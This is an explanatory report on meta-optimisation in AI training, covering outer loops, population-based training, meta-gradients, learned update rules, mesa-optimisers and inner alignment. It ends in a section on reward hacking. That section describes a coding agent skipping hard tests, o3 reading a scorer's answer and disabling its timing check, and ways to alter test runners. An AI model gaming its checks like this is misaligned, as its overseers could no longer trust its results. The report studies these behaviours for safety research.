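# Meta-optimisation in AI training: how an outer optimiser shapes a learned policy

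## The levels of optimisation in AI training

Meta-optimisation is the optimisation of an optimisation process. In AI the underlying process is usually training, in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model scores well on some task. A meta-optimiser works one level up. It compares the results of whole training runs and changes how later runs go, or which trained models are kept. An engineer who trains the same model at ten learning speeds and keeps the best one is doing meta-optimisation by hand. *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues, 2020) traces "learning to learn" to 1987, when Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed networks that take their own weights as input and predict changes to them.

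AI safety researchers care about these levels for two reasons. A process that selects among trained models may favour behaviour that ordinary training on the same score would not. Training might also produce a model that performs its own optimisation towards a goal nobody chose. Both ideas depend on distinguishing the levels, which is harder because related literatures use "inner" and "outer" in opposite senses.

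### Ordinary training

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights and written together as θ. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, presents training as large-scale curve-fitting, the same in concept as drawing a line through data points. For example, a network that sorts pictures of cats from pictures of dogs can take a colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels as 30,000 numbers and map them to 0 for a dog or 1 for a cat. A loss function L(θ) measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels, and training adjusts θ to make the loss small.

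The standard method is gradient descent. The gradient ∇L(θ) lists how steeply the loss rises as each parameter increases, so the algorithm moves every parameter a little the other way:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \nabla L(\theta)$$

The learning rate α sets the size of the step. Suppose a model has one parameter, the loss is (θ − 3)², and training starts at θ = 0. The slope there is −6, so with α = 0.1 the first step takes θ to 0.6. The second takes it to 1.08, and after ten steps θ is about 2.68, close to the minimum at 3. Real networks have billions of parameters, but the same rule updates each one.

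Many tasks come without correct labels. In reinforcement learning, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes it, an agent takes an action, and its environment returns a new state and a reward, a number for how good that state is. The policy is the rule that turns each state into an action, written π, or π_θ when a neural network with weights θ computes it. An episode is one complete attempt at the task, such as a maze from entrance to exit or a single maths problem for a language model. Training adjusts θ to raise the policy's expected total reward per episode, and the gradient step above still applies if L is the negative of that expected total.

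A grader assigns the reward. It may be a test suite, a person, or a reward model, which is a second network trained to predict human ratings. The training algorithm uses the grader's number to change θ. Whether the policy itself ever represents or values that number is a separate, contested question.

### A second loop around the first

Gradient descent changes θ and leaves the rest of the recipe alone. Someone, or something, still has to pick the learning rate, the starting values of θ and the loss function itself. Van Duijn and colleagues call such choices hyperparameters, and they describe learning them as a training loop around a training loop. Write φ for whatever the outer loop controls, θ_T(φ) for the policy that the inner loop reaches after T steps under those settings, and J for the score by which the outer loop judges the result. The outer loop then looks for

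$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi} J(\theta_T(\varphi))$$

where "arg min" means the value of φ that makes J smallest. The formula unfolds from the inside. Fix φ, run T gradient steps, score the policy that comes out, change φ, and start again.

Grefenstette, Amos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalized Inner Loop Meta-Learning*, give nearly the same formula and list some things φ can hold: a learning rate, the weights of several tasks within one loss, the values of θ at the start of training. They also point out that the inner loop typically stops before it converges. That detail matters more than it seems to, and the one-parameter example shows why. Let the outer loop control only α. After ten steps the inner loop reaches

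$$\theta_{10}(\alpha) = 3 - 3(1 - 2\alpha)^{10}$$

If J is the same as the inner loss, the best choice is α = 0.5, which reaches 3 in one step. Suppose instead that J is best for policies that end at 2, while the inner loss still has its minimum at 3. An outer loop that controls only the learning rate can choose α ≈ 0.052, so that ten steps of gradient descent on the inner loss end almost exactly at 2. With unlimited steps the policy would still converge to 3, so the outer loop's influence in this toy case depends entirely on when training stops. Other choices of φ, such as the loss function, have effects that more training would not remove.

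Hospedales and colleagues describe the outer loop as a leader and the inner loop as a follower, which depends on the settings it receives and cannot change them while it runs. Both loops tend to fit whatever scores them. Hanada warns students about a common example of this mistake in the outer loop, where they try several network designs and keep the one that does best on the test data. The choice then fits the test data, so the test no longer measures how the design will do on new data. Careful practitioners hold back a third set of data for making the choice.

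What counts as an outer loop is partly a matter of taste. Hospedales and colleagues reserve the term "meta-learning" for systems with an explicit outer objective and an inner algorithm optimised end to end against it, which excludes random search over hyperparameters. Van Duijn and colleagues use the term much more broadly, treating the usual way of building a language model, pretraining on a large body of text and then fine-tuning on a narrower task, as a single round of metalearning. Neither definition suits the question of how outside selection affects a policy. For that question, random search and evolutionary selection both count as outer loops, because they evaluate the results of finished training and act on them. Pretraining followed by fine-tuning counts only if someone looks at the outcome and goes back to change the training recipe.

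"Second-order" is another phrase with two meanings. Applied to these systems it means a loop around a loop. In numerical optimisation it usually means the use of second derivatives, and the two can come apart. Grefenstette and colleagues differentiate J backwards through the inner steps, each of which already contains a gradient, so derivatives of derivatives do appear in their method. The Reptile algorithm, from *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2018), computes none. It starts from weights φ, takes k ordinary gradient steps on a randomly drawn task to reach new weights φ̃, and then moves the starting point a fraction ε of the way there:

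$$\varphi \leftarrow \varphi + \varepsilon(\tilde{\varphi} - \varphi)$$

Reptile is a first-order method in the numerical sense because it uses only first derivatives. It is also second-order in the sense that it has two nested optimisation loops. From here on, "order" refers to the number of nested loops.

### Meta-optimisers, base optimisers and mesa-optimisers

So far there are two levels, an outer loop and the gradient descent inside it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) added a third below them, and most later AI safety writing on the subject uses its terms. The base optimiser is the algorithm that sets the policy's parameters, usually gradient descent, and it scores policies by the base objective. A meta-optimiser, one level above, is meant to produce a good base optimiser. A mesa-optimiser, one level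 below, is a learned policy that is itself an optimiser, and the criterion it uses internally is its mesa-objective.

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through a space of possibilities (outputs, plans, strategies) for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Gradient descent qualifies because it searches through parameter values, as does a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves. Most image classifiers do not qualify. Training has made their errors rare, but they compute each label without searching for the one that would minimise error.

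What a system is *optimised for* can differ from what it *optimises for*. The standard illustration is a bottle cap. A human designer searched through possible shapes to find one that keeps water in the bottle very reliably. The cap itself is a piece of rigid plastic that runs no search, so it is optimised for holding water in but optimises for nothing. *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (Filan, 2018) presents this example, giving much of the credit to Abram Demski, and adds a harder one. Filan's liver does about as much for Filan's bank balance as any liver could, given how the rest of the body works, because Filan has to be alive to earn money. It would still be odd to call the liver an income maximiser.

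Both examples count against definitions that look only at results. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger gave another reason to look inside the system. Two networks can behave identically throughout training, one by searching for actions that serve an objective and the other by following rules of thumb, and may then act very differently in a new situation. The difficulty with this approach is that someone has to recognise a search among billions of weights. Hubinger and colleagues conceded that nobody had a formal specification of optimisation to check a network against, and Filan, in a later review of his bottle-cap post, knew of no definition that had since met this need.

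Hubinger and colleagues chose "mesa" as an opposite to "meta". They gloss "meta" as Greek for "above" and "mesa" as "below", taking the latter from Joe Cheal's article *What is the opposite of meta?*, although in Greek the word is closer to "inside" or "in the middle". They use the terms to place meta-optimisation one level above the base optimiser and mesa-optimisation one level below. They apply the term "mesa-optimiser" to a whole network when the algorithm it has learned is an optimisation algorithm, and reject the reading that it means a small agent inside the network.

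Designers build a meta-optimiser specifically to improve a training process, but mesa-optimisation can arise on any task, whether or not they want it, if an internal search helps the policy score well. The designers specify the base objective, while the mesa-objective is whatever criterion training leaves in the network, and it may differ from the base objective in ways that training never exposes. A base optimiser shapes the policy only during training, whereas a mesa-optimiser would run every time the policy runs, including after deployment, when no outer process is correcting it.

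Meta-optimiser and mesa-optimiser are roles, and one system can fill both. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a chain of AI services in which each builds the next. A service in the middle is a meta-optimiser relative to the one it builds, and may be a mesa-optimiser relative to the one that built it. On the AXRP podcast, Hubinger similarly described mesa-optimisation as the case where gradient descent "itself becomes a meta optimizer", because the system it is adjusting has started to optimise.

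### Which loop is the inner one

Once there are three levels, "inner" and "outer" can refer to any neighbouring pair, and different groups of researchers have settled on different pairs.

In meta-learning, gradient descent on the policy is the inner loop. Hospedales and colleagues use "inner", "lower" and "base" interchangeably for the algorithm that solves a task, and "outer", "upper" or "meta" for the one that improves it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), a safety paper, follows the same convention and calls the number of inner steps per outer step the interval, which is T in the formula above.

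Research on language models often applies these terms one level down. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, used "inner loop" for in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. Gradient descent then becomes the *outer* loop, and *When Context Sticks* (2026) still describes it that way. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) maps this usage onto the alignment terms, with weight training as the outer "base" algorithm and in-context learning as the inner "mesa-optimization". Much alignment writing also calls gradient descent the outer optimiser, understandably, because it acts on the network from outside, while the optimiser that worries these writers would be inside the network. A textbook by Van Duijn and colleagues reverses the GPT-3 usage, treating the pretrained model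 as the inner loop of in-context learning and the examples in the prompt as guiding the outer loop.

Leike, who co-wrote the 2020 paper with Krueger and Maharaj, uses the words differently again in *What is inner alignment?* There the "outer policy" is the learned network. It goes through a series of outer episodes, each of which is a new learning problem, such as an unfamiliar game. Within each outer episode, it plays several inner episodes and keeps its memory from one to the next. Over time the network learns how to learn a game. "Outer" here refers to the level at which the network trains, not to a process that judges training runs.

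Engineers who spread training across many machines use the terms "inner optimizer" and "outer optimizer" differently. *Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo* (2025) describes a method in which several copies of a model each take a hundred or so steps with an inner optimizer, and an outer optimizer then merges their progress into one shared set of weights. Both adjust the same parameters and neither changes how the model learns, so by the definitions above they are two parts of a single base optimiser.

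The most easily misread pair of terms is "inner alignment" and "outer alignment", also from Hubinger and colleagues. Outer alignment is the match between the base objective and what the programmers want. Inner alignment is the match between the base objective and the mesa-objective. They are named this way because the first involves people outside the machine learning system, while the second lies wholly within it. Neither term refers to an outer loop, and a system without one can fail at both.

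The rest of this report follows the meta-learning convention, even where a cited paper uses different terms. The inner loop is ordinary training, in which a base optimiser updates a policy's parameters. The outer loop is any process that uses the results of inner loops to change their settings, rules or rewards, or to select which models to keep. Neither loop includes what a policy does while it runs, such as in-context learning. The term "mesa-optimiser" applies only to a policy that searches among options using a criterion it represents internally.

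## How an outer loop shapes what an inner learner becomes

The policy that an outer loop produces depends on which settings φ the loop controls, how much training happens before it measures J, and whether it keeps the trained weights or only the training recipe that produced them.

### Population-based training

Random search, the simplest automatic outer loop, trains every policy to the end before it keeps the best, so bad settings get as much computing time as good ones. Each policy also keeps the same settings throughout, even if a high learning rate suits the start of training and a low one the end. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, kept the parallel runs but let them copy one another partway through. For reinforcement learning, one version of their algorithm goes like this:

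1. Give every policy in a population random starting weights and random hyperparameters, and train each one by gradient descent.
2. After a set amount of training, score each policy by its average reward over its last ten episodes.
3. If a policy ranks in the bottom fifth, overwrite its weights and hyperparameters with those of a policy drawn at random from the top fifth.
4. Multiply each copied hyperparameter by 1.2 or 0.8, chosen at random, and carry on training.

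The populations held between 10 and 80 policies, and each policy trained for one to ten million steps in its environment between comparisons. No central process has to coordinate them, because each policy looks up the others' latest scores at its own checkpoint and either continues training or replaces itself.

The outer score can differ from the inner loss, and it needs no gradient because the outer loop uses it only to rank policies. In machine translation, for example, Jaderberg and colleagues trained each model by gradient descent on its usual loss, while the outer loop selected models by BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations that gradient descent usually cannot optimise directly.

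Their toy example shows how an outer loop can make up for a flawed inner loss. A model has two weights, a and b, and its true score is 1.2 − (a² + b²), which is highest when both are zero. Gradient descent has access only to a substitute, 1.2 − (h₁a² + h₂b²), in which h₁ and h₂ are hyperparameters. Two workers start at a = b = 0.9. One has h = (1, 0) and shrinks only a, while the other has h = (0, 1) and shrinks only b. Left alone, each finishes with a true score of about 0.4. When the weaker worker copies the stronger one's weights every four steps and slightly changes its own h, they reach the optimum of 1.2, with most of the improvement coming from the copying.

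On real tasks, Jaderberg and colleagues compared the method with random search using the same number of workers. It raised the best policy's average score from 93% to 106% of human performance on 3D maze and navigation levels, and from 147% to 181% on four Atari games. On small StarCraft II tasks, the score rose only from 36% to 39%. In translation, they compared the method with a baseline that engineers had already tuned heavily, and the test score rose from 22.30 to 22.65.

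Copying both the weights and the hyperparameters helped more than copying either alone. Changing the hyperparameters during training also mattered. New runs that used a population's final hyperparameters from the start got only part of the benefit. On one maze level, where the policy has to remember where the goal is, the population gradually lengthened the stretch of experience over which the network learned to use its memory, though nobody had designed that schedule.

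Because population-based training copies whole sets of weights, a policy that happens to find a good strategy early soon has descendants throughout the population, which Jaderberg and colleagues count as an advantage. But copying also spreads everything else in the policy's weights, including habits that had nothing to do with its score. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike used population-based training to test whether an outer loop can change behaviour while the reward stays the same.

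Population-based training is greedy because it judges policies on recent performance. It can discard a setting whose benefits would appear only after the next comparison. Populations of ten or fewer policies gave worse and more variable results because they had too little variety to recover from a bad early choice. Jaderberg and colleagues found that 20 to 40 policies were enough for consistent gains.

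### Meta-gradients

Population-based training has to try a training setting to find out how well it works. When every part of the inner update is differentiable, the derivative of the outer loss with respect to the setting shows which way to change it. This derivative is called a *meta-gradient*.

The one-parameter example is small enough to work by hand. The inner loss is (θ − 3)², and the inner loop takes a single step of size α from θ₀:

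$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - 2\alpha(\theta_0 - 3), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta_1 - 3 = (1 - 2\alpha)(\theta_0 - 3)$$

Let the outer loss be J = (θ₁ − 3)². The learning rate affects J only through θ₁, so the chain rule splits the derivative into two factors:

$$\frac{dJ}{d\alpha} = \frac{dJ}{d\theta_1}\cdot\frac{d\theta_1}{d\alpha} = 2(\theta_1 - 3)\cdot\bigl(-2(\theta_0 - 3)\bigr) = -4(1 - 2\alpha)(\theta_0 - 3)^2$$

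With θ₀ = 0 and α = 0.1, the inner step moves θ to 0.6, and the derivative of the resulting loss with respect to α is −28.8. The negative derivative means a larger learning rate would have reduced the loss further. An outer step of size 0.01 raises α to 0.388. Repeating the process from θ = 0 raises α to 0.469, then 0.491, and on towards 0.5, where the derivative is zero and a single inner step moves θ exactly to 3.

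The two losses can still differ, as they did in the earlier ten-step example. With J = (θ₁ − 2)², the same procedure gives α = 1/3.

Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to a choice that affects what a policy learns to do, as well as how fast it learns. Reinforcement learning algorithms rarely maximise raw reward. They maximise a *return*, which usually counts later rewards for less:

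$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 the policy learns to maximise only the next reward, the extreme case of myopic training. At γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps later still counts for 37% of its value, and at 0.995 for 61%. A second setting, λ, controls how far the algorithm relies on rewards it has observed rather than on the network's predictions of later reward. Engineers normally fix both before training.

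Xu and colleagues let an outer loop adjust γ and λ during training. The algorithm first updates the policy on one batch of experience, using their current values. It then evaluates the updated policy on another batch, with a return computed from fixed reference values of γ and λ. It uses the chain rule to calculate how the two settings affected that evaluation, and adjusts them accordingly. This happens at every policy update in a single training run, so the outer loop doesn't compare finished policies. In the main experiments, the meta-gradient counted only the settings' immediate effect on the latest update.

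The researchers tested it on 57 Atari games and reported the median score as a percentage of human performance. With games starting from positions sampled from human play and a discount of 0.995, the ordinary algorithm scored 211.9%. Adapting γ raised this to 267.9%, and adapting both γ and λ raised it to 292.9%. Adapting λ alone made little difference, and when games started in a different way, it lowered the score from 257.1% to 246.5%.

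Xu and colleagues fed the current γ and λ into the policy as extra inputs, because a network that had adapted to a return with a short horizon would be wrong as soon as the outer loop lengthened that horizon. Without these inputs, adapting γ scored only 183%, worse than keeping it fixed. In most systems an outer loop affects a policy only through training, but these inputs also let the policy's behaviour depend directly on the outer loop's current settings.

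Mathematically, the outer measure can also use a longer horizon than the inner return. Xu and colleagues remark in a footnote that its horizon could be longer than that of the original problem, perhaps spanning many episodes. A policy trained to maximise return only within the current episode could therefore still be shaped by results across several episodes.

### Learning within a policy: RL²

A policy can also adapt to a new task without any change to its weights. A recurrent neural network keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that it carries forward and updates at each step. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) used this hidden state to store what the policy learns about a new task.

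Their training runs in trials. In each trial, the system draws a new task, such as a maze, and the policy plays several episodes of it. At each step the policy receives the new state, its previous action, the reward that followed and a flag showing whether the episode has ended. The system keeps the policy's hidden state between episodes and resets it only when the trial ends. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the weights to raise the total discounted reward of the *whole trial*. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the result as slow learning in the weights, which change once per K episodes, and fast adaptation in the hidden state throughout those episodes.

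Summing reward over a whole trial rather than a single episode favours policies that gather information early, even if the reward for each event stays the same. In the maze task, the target stays in the same place for all of a trial's episodes. The policy gains 1 for reaching it and loses 0.04 for each step. The best strategy is to explore the maze efficiently in the first episode and go straight to the target in the rest. An algorithm that scored each episode separately would not credit exploration in the first episode for the higher reward it makes possible in later ones.

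Duan and colleagues tested the learned strategies on bandit problems, where a player repeatedly chooses among slot-machine arms with unknown chances of paying out. With 10 arms and 100 pulls, the trained network collected 83.5 rewards on average, compared with 49.9 for random play and 82.8 for the Gittins index, a strategy that is optimal for a closely related version of the problem. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network collected 438.9, fewer than the Gittins index's 463.7. The training algorithm caused this shortfall. When the researchers trained the same network to imitate the Gittins index, it performed as well as the index, so the network could represent a better strategy than reinforcement learning had found.

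Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) arrived at nearly the same design in *Learning to reinforcement learn*. They trained a network on 20,000 two-armed bandit problems, then froze its weights and gave it 300 new problems. It still learned which arm was better within each problem, and lost less reward than two standard algorithms, though more than the Gittins index. When they retrained the network without reward as an input, it did no better than chance.

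The learned procedure can work differently from the algorithm that produced it. Wang and colleagues explain that it can have its own effective learning rate and its own way of exploring, fitted to the tasks it was trained on. Researchers disagree about whether such a procedure is optimisation as Hubinger and colleagues define it.

A single base optimiser makes all the weight updates in RL², so RL² amounts to ordinary training with a very long episode, although meta-learning researchers usually call these updates an outer loop. Its lesson for outer loops is that a policy can learn to give up reward early in exchange for more later when training adds up reward over a longer horizon.

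### Learned update rules

The outer loop in Xu's experiments tunes two numbers in a rule that people wrote. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) replaces most of the rule itself with a neural network called Learned Policy Gradient.

Each agent in the system produces a policy and a vector of 30 numbers with no assigned meaning. The rule network takes as input the rewards, the ends of episodes, the discount factor, the probability the agent gave to each action it took, and the 30 numbers, all from a stretch of the agent's experience. It outputs targets for how to shift the probability of each action and what the 30 numbers should have been. Gradient descent moves the agent towards those targets. The rule network doesn't receive the game's images or the identity of the actions, so it can train agents in quite different kinds of games.

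The outer loop runs many agents at once, each in its own environment. After every few agent updates, it differentiates back through those updates to find how the rule's parameters affected the agents' returns, averages the gradients over all the agents and adjusts the rule. When an agent's allotted training, or "lifetime", ends, the system replaces it with a new agent that has random weights, but keeps the rule.

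At first the 30 numbers had no meaning and no useful effect on the policy. Over the outer training they came to encode something close to a value function, the prediction of future reward that human designers build into most reinforcement learning algorithms. The outer training used only three families of toy worlds, mostly small grids. The rule beat a standard human-designed algorithm on most of these worlds and also trained agents to respectable scores on some Atari games.

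The system needed another outer loop to work. The best learning rate differed between worlds, so training across them corrected the same rule in contradictory ways. Oh and colleagues added a separate process that chose each agent's learning rate at the start of its lifetime and learned from the return at the end.

DiscoRL takes the same approach at much larger scale. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's page accompanying a *Nature* article, describes a network that starts as a random update rule and improves as a large population of agents learns from it. The researchers discovered one version, Disco57, on the 57 standard Atari games and then used it, without further adjustment, to train new agents on two other collections of games. Adding those collections to the training set produced a second version, Disco103. They tested both versions on three more games, Crafter,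 NetHack and Sokoban, which were in neither training set. Across these benchmarks the discovered rules beat the best existing algorithms or came close, and the rules improved as the training environments became more numerous and varied.

Discovery at this scale takes a lot of compute. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) reports that Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 of Google's TPUv3 processor cores. Disco57 reached its best form after about 600 million steps per Atari game, or 34 billion in total. The agents' lifetimes ranged from 20 million to 200 million steps, so this outer loop could reward progress over far longer stretches than one that measures only the effect of the next update.

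### How far learned rules transfer

Gaspard trained small agents with Disco103 for four million steps on six human-designed tasks and compared them with agents trained by DQN, a well-known algorithm from 2015. The learned rule did better on two Atari games, scoring 874 to DQN's 409 on Qbert and 441 to 389 on Seaquest. It did worse on the other four tasks, including a moon-landing simulation where it scored 94 to DQN's 188. Gaspard's agents read a game's memory instead of its screen and trained for far less time than those in DeepMind's Atari evaluation, so the comparison doesn't contradict DiscoRL's own results. But it shows that a rule's advantage can disappear when the learner and the amount of training change.

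Gaspard ran a discovery process with little compute, about 616 GPU-hours, using sixteen games made from random neural networks in place of human-designed ones. The resulting rule trained better agents than its untrained starting point did on all 26 games tested, but it did worse than DQN on all six human-designed tasks. Results varied greatly with the random start. On Space Invaders, three agents scored between 271 and 284, close to DQN's average of 297, while two scored 19 and 34.

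Gaspard's rule may have done poorly on Acrobot because of the random games it was trained on. In Acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum has to build momentum before it can swing up to its goal. Agents trained by the rule almost never managed this in the first 500,000 steps, though four out of five did by four million. The random games rewarded agents at every step and ended after 128 steps, and Gaspard suggests that such games offer few examples of problems that require looking far ahead.

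An outer loop can also misjudge an agent when other agents are learning alongside it. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) used Disco103 to train agents with partners that were also learning. In a short navigation experiment, the team's return rose by 1.07. But when the trained agent was paired with its partner's original, untrained version, the return was 0.12 lower than before training, because the partner had learned to compensate for the agent. An outer loop that selected agents by team return would have kept that agent and counted it as an improvement. With eight times as much training, Disco103 overtook the standard human-designed method in both team return and improvement with unfamiliar partners, so the early comparison had also ranked the algorithms wrongly.

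Language models can now run the search for a learning rule. *RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) starts from working reinforcement learning code and divides it into five components, such as the loss for predicting future reward. A language model proposes rewrites of one component at a time and later of several together. Each candidate program trains an agent for 50,000 steps. Promising candidates get 200,000 steps, and the five best get the full million, repeated with three random seeds. This reduces the computation for a search from an estimated 1,330 GPU-hours to 87. It presumably also favours programs whose agents learn quickly at the start, since a slow starter may never get the longer run.

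Li and colleagues report improvements on all 26 combinations of task and algorithm that they tried, with median gains of 32% to 84% depending on the algorithm. The gains were smaller when the starting code was already good, with a median of 2.6% over strong open-source implementations. Some of the largest gains also depend heavily on the random seed. One evolved program for a robot-arm task scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9 on three seeds. The published winner is the best of five finalists, chosen on a few runs, so luck probably accounts for part of its margin.

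Some mechanisms did recur across separate searches. In 21 of 22 winning programs for two of the algorithms, the search had replaced the standard prediction loss with one less sensitive to extreme errors. Chance would not easily explain this agreement. It is hard to say how this kind of search compares with meta-gradients or population-based training. Goldie, Wang and colleagues complained of a severe lack of comparisons between methods in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025).

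### When the best training reward is not the goal

One of RLDiscover's five components processes rewards, so its search can change the reward that the inner learner trains on without changing the outer score. For a limited learner, the best reward to train on is often different from what the designer wants.

The one-parameter example shows why. The designer wants θ to end at 3. The learner starts at 0 and takes a single step with α fixed at 0.1, but the outer loop can now choose the target c in the inner loss (θ − c)². One step takes θ to 0.2c, so setting c = 3 gets the learner only to 0.6, and the best choice is c = 15. With ten steps, the best target drops to about 3.36, and with unlimited steps it is 3. The distorted target compensates for the learner having too few steps, so it does harm when the learner gets more. If c stays at 15, a learner that takes ten steps overshoots to 13.4.

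Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, stated the general problem. Let F be the designer's measure, which they call fitness by analogy with evolution. Let h(r, E) be the whole history of a given agent as it learns in environment E from reward function r. The optimal reward is then

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_{E}\bigl[F(h(r, E))\bigr]$$

where the average runs over the environments the agent might face. This is the outer-loop formula again, with the reward function in the place of φ and a score to maximise instead of a loss to minimise. The learner works only with r, and F enters only when the outer loop compares one reward function with another.

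The test used a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. An agent learned by trial and error for 75,000 steps. Each time it ate, it was not hungry for one step, and its fitness rose by one. Drinking did not add to its fitness, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. After each drink, thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 per step.

The outer search tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave a fixed reward to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The winner gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, 1.0 for being fed and thirsty, and 0.5 for being fed and not thirsty. The agent was so rarely fed that Singh and colleagues left the last two states out of their analysis, although their values seem to favour thirst. The important feature was the gap of 0.04 between the first two values, which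 penalised thirst while the agent was hungry. Every reward function that beat the best one based on food alone had such a penalty. The penalty also had to be small, because an agent rewarded too much for avoiding thirst kept itself from getting thirsty but ate too little.

The outer loop gave the agent a reward for water, although water counted for nothing in the measure the search was maximising. A perfect planner would not have needed this reward, since it could work out that drinking makes eating possible. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) calls the choice of reward a "meta-optimization problem" and argues that a well-chosen reward helps because the learner is limited.

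In the main test, an agent hunted for worms in three dead-end corridors and could plan only a fixed number of moves ahead. When the worm was further away than that, a reward for eating worms could not guide its planning. Adding a reward for actions the agent had not tried recently made it search the corridors systematically. This reward helped agents with intermediate planning depths, in some cases as much as planning two more moves ahead would have. It did not help agents that could not plan at all, or those that could plan eight moves ahead, which was enough to reach any worm.

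In a variant, the agent had no limit on how far ahead it could plan, but it could not see a worm until it stood on the same square. Trained on the designer's own measure, it ate almost nothing, far less than an agent that moved at random. With the best reward, it ate 0.0745 worms per step, about two-thirds of what an agent with an adequate memory achieved. That reward put a weight of 0.989 on novelty and only 0.147 on eating worms, so anyone inferring the designer's purpose from it would have concluded that the designer wanted the agent to explore.

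Both experiments search by trying many reward functions on fresh agents. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) instead adjusted the reward by gradient ascent during a single agent's lifetime. Xu and colleagues later took a similar approach with the discount factor.

### Ordinary training and meta-optimisation compared

The first two rows of the table are ordinary training, with RL² as its long-horizon form. The rest are outer loops.

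| Process | What varies | What is scored | Over what horizon | What is passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | The policy's weights | The policy's outputs or actions | One batch of examples, or one episode | The updated weights |
| RL² | The policy's weights | Total reward in a trial | Several episodes of the same task | The updated weights; the hidden state lasts until the trial ends |
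| Population-based training | Hyperparameters, and which policies survive | Each policy's recent performance | The last ten episodes, after millions of steps of training | A successful policy's weights, with altered hyperparameters |
| Meta-gradients (Xu and colleagues) | The discount factor and λ | The updated policy's return on other experience | The effect of one update | The new settings, while the same policy trains on |
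| Learned update rules (DiscoRL) | The rule that updates the agents | The returns of agents that learn from the rule | Many updates, in lifetimes of up to 200 million steps | The rule alone |
| Code search (RLDiscover) | The program that trains the agent | The trained agent's return | 50,000 to one million steps of training | The program, with written notes on what worked |
| Optimal reward search (Singh and colleagues) | The reward function | The designer's own measure | The agent's whole lifetime of 75,000 steps | The reward function alone |

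## How reward hacking and reward-seeking differ from outer-loop optimisation

Suppose a company trains a coding agent, a language model that can edit and run programs, to repair faulty programs. After each repair, a test suite runs the program, and the agent's reward is the share of tests that don't fail. One week the pass rate jumps, and an engineer discovers that the agent has been marking the hardest tests "skip", so they don't run and therefore can't fail.

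An agent that raises its pass rate by skipping tests is *reward hacking*, which means scoring well by a route the designers did not intend. It may also be *reward-seeking*, which means acting on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, but the skipped tests alone do not show whether it is. If the company trained several versions of the agent and kept the one with the highest pass rate, an *outer loop* also helped put this agent into use. Reward hacking is a behaviour, reward-seeking is part of the agent's motivation, and the outer loop is a process the company applies to its agents. People often confuse the three because each can raise the score.

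### Reward hacking

A reader who knows what the designers wanted can identify reward hacking from a record of what the agent did. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, describes such records for OpenAI's o3 model. In one, METR asked o3 to write a fast routine for a graphics chip. The scoring program had already computed the right answer to check o3's. The code o3 wrote searched the running program for that answer, returned it, and disabled the step that let the scorer measure the true running time.

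METR found such cases by inspecting suspiciously high scores and by having another model flag runs for people to check. It found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on one collection of tasks. On another collection, where o3 could see the whole scoring function, the rate was more than 43 times as high. Some cases were hard to classify. In one programming task, agents often wrongly assumed that the answers were stored somewhere and wrote code to read them. METR counted this as reward hacking, though it could not have raised the agents' scores.

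*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists four kinds of reward hacking, and the coding agent could use any of them. If another model graded its work, it could write in whatever style that model overrates. It could store the expected outputs of the tests it can see, or alter the program that runs the tests. It could also neglect whatever nobody measures, and submit a repair that passes every test but that no engineer could maintain.

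An agent can hack its reward without knowing that a grader exists. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a post by researchers at OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, gives the example of a model that always adds `pytest.mark.skip`, a Python marker for skipping a test, to difficult tests. Training can build that habit without the model ever reasoning about reward. In an older example, an agent learned to play a boat-racing game by circling to collect power-ups instead of finishing the race. METR points out that the agent had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented or how people meant the game to be played, so it could not have known that it was cheating. Reward hacking also does not require an outer loop, since a single training run on a flawed reward is enough to produce it.

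### When a score can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, published in 2022, gave the first formal definition. They compare a true reward, which captures what the designers want, with a proxy, which is the reward they actually use. Write J₁(π) for the total true reward that policy π can expect and J₂(π) for its total proxy reward. The two rewards are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains some π and π′ for which

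$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

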